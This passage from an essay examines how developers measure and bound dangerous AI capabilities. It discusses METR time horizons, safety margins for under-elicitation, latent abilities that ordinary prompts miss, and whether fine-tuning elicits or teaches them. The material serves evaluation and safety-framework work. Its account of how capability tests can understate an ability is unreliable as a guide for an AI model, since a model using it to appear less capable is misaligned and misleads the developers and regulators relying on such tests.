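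Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks for METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The report's full title adds that abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it, and such tests are becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January suite.

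The remaining failures are mostly on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures could reassure someone who worries about AI taking over AI research, but they are harder to investigate. A computer can check 1,000 attempts at a programming task overnight, whereas an expert has to read every proposed evaluation, so testers will usually try fewer methods on judgement tasks before giving up.

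### The size of the gap and the safety margin

The gap in performance between the first and best elicitation varies. It can be large on harmless tasks. For example, thinking raised the share of facts that GPT-5 could recall from 62% to 84%.

METR's comparison gives a lower range. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, it gave five models the same tasks in both set-ups. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, and OpenAI's o3 had 94 minutes and 78. Both models did significantly better with the old software, but METR reports no such advantage for the other three. When it tried three models on the larger set of tasks, the two set-ups gave nearly the same horizons. Both set-ups came from a competent team, so the comparison probably understates what a tester could miss with a careless first attempt. In 2024, METR could not confidently put an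 upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 models, partly because small changes to the software around them had produced substantial gains.

A *safety margin* allows for this gap. The developer raises the measured score by as much as better elicitation might plausibly add, then checks whether the result is still below the danger threshold. METR's protocol includes such an adjustment, and the EU Code calls for a margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation.

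Suppose the threshold is 60 minutes and a model's horizon is 10 minutes, with an upper limit of 16. If later elicitation might double the horizon, doubling the upper limit gives 32 minutes, and the model passes. METR's January estimates show horizons doubling about every 131 days since 2023. If the developer wants the result to cover an improved version due in 131 days, that trend would raise the figure to 64 minutes, and the model fails. The margin therefore depends on how long the conclusion has to hold as well as on how good the testers are.

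The doubling for better elicitation is the hardest part to justify. The developer could set this factor using METR's suggestion of a second team. After each evaluation, another group would spend a month trying to improve the score, and the developer would record the ratio between the two results. If the largest ratio in ten evaluations was 2.5, there would be about a 1 in 11 chance of a larger ratio in the next evaluation, assuming that it resembles the earlier ones. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 would require 19 earlier evaluations. Even then, the second teams can only find methods people know to look for. A margin based on models tested before chain-of-thought prompting became common would probably have been too small afterwards.

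### When fine-tuning elicits an ability and when it teaches one

Fine-tuning is the most powerful method on METR's list, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it changes the model. If a model fails a task, trains on 500 solved examples and then succeeds, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

This doubt does not arise in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), because Park and colleagues tested for a hidden ability without changing the model's weights. They trained small image generators on simple shapes, leaving out one combination of features, such as small blue objects. For part of the training, the models did not draw the missing combination when given an ordinary prompt, but did draw it when the researchers adjusted their internal states or exaggerated the prompt. The same interventions did not work earlier in training,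 which suggests that they revealed the ability rather than supplied it. The result shows that a model can have an ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal. It does not show how common this is in large language models, because the models tested were tiny and had only a few clearly defined features to learn.

Abilities can also come and go during training. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked models that connect images with text. Although the training used only the names of objects, one measure of ability on material outside the training data rose from about 13.9 to peaks of between 15.6 and 17.7, then fell. A tester who saw only the final score could not tell that the ability had ever appeared. A developer would have to test separately whether the ability was still there at the end, because the peak does not show that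 it was.

For fine-tuned language models, the amount of data is the most obvious clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn it into a measurement. Before the model trains on each example, they record how badly it predicts the answer, in bits. They subtract the finished model's average error on new examples, and add up the differences:

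EDL = Σ (error on each example before training on it − final average error on new examples)

The total, called the *excess description length*, estimates how much usable information the model absorbed from the training data. Suppose two models start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, with an error of 1 bit per question, and both reach an error of 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model improves abruptly after ten examples, so its total is 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. The second improves steadily, so its total is about 450 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first looks much more like a model that already had the ability.

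Even so, a small total does not prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about a rule. If the answers are in a code that shifts every letter by seven places, one example may teach the model the shift, which it could not have known beforehand. The first few examples may also teach only the format of the answers, which improves the model's predictions without adding any ability.

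Slow learning doesn't show that the model started with no knowledge, either. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on the standard codes for medical signs and symptoms. The model learned codes more accurately if it already had some latent knowledge of them, and faster if it had more. But it still took about four to eight passes through the training data to learn even the codes it had the most latent knowledge of. For facts like these, there are degrees between "already present" and "taught".

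Transfer to untrained items is a second clue, and it works best for arbitrary facts. Nobody can work out the code for one symptom from the code for another. If training on half of the codes made the model recall many of the others, it must have stored those already, because they were not in the training examples. Transfer is weaker evidence that a model already had a skill. A model that trains on 500 examples of finding faults in software and then finds faults in new programs has not just memorised the answers, but it may have learned a method from the examples.

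A control model can help separate these explanations, just as Chomsky's recovered patient had to be compared with someone who had never learned English. The ideal control has the same size and general ability as the tested model, but its developer removed material on the dangerous subject from its original training data. Suppose both models fail at first, and after the same 500 examples the tested model solves 60% of new problems and the control solves 10%. The examples alone then seem to account for a success rate of about 10%, and most of the tested model's success must come from something it learned earlier. If the control solves 55%, then probably either the examples taught the skill or any good model can quickly build it from more general abilities. A smaller or older control is cheaper, but it may do badly only because it learns more slowly.

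For safety, it matters most who has the examples. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computation. Most of those people could not obtain an ability that needs 50,000 expert solutions, and anyone who already has the solutions may not need the model. But if 500 publicly available examples are enough, anyone with the model's weights could use them to produce the ability. A developer that plans to release the weights therefore gains little reassurance from knowing that the examples taught the ability rather than elicited it.

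### When elicitation overstates the danger

Testers can also overestimate a model's ability. An expert who corrects a model at every step may end up doing the task, as Socrates did when he drew the diagonal for Meno's slave. Counting repaired failures as successes also makes the estimated success rate too high if the model would have failed later in the task for another reason. METR also tells evaluators to look for memorised solutions and faulty scoring, but to require specific evidence before they discount a success, since a developer could otherwise use these problems as an excuse to dismiss it.

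Even a model that passes a test fairly may not do as well in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that at an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts are extrapolated from another index of ability, so the ratios do not measure an error in METR's tests. But METR agrees with the general point, and says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones.

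How much this should reassure a developer depends on the danger. Running a company's research for a month is messy, and a model that succeeds only on tidy tasks may be of little use for it. But someone who wants to break into a computer can choose a target with a clear sign of success, try hundreds of times and ignore the failures, so a generous test may be quite realistic in that case.

The EU Code's requirement that tests match what likely misusers could do seems the best answer to both worries, and it implies reporting more than one score. Suppose a model solves none of 50 dangerous tasks with ordinary prompts, 3 with professional tools and many attempts, and 30 after fine-tuning. If only the developer can fine-tune the model, and its weights are secure, the relevant score for offering it through a website is 3, which is already high enough to need some safeguard. If the developer wants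 to publish the weights, the relevant score is 30, because others could then fine-tune the model too.
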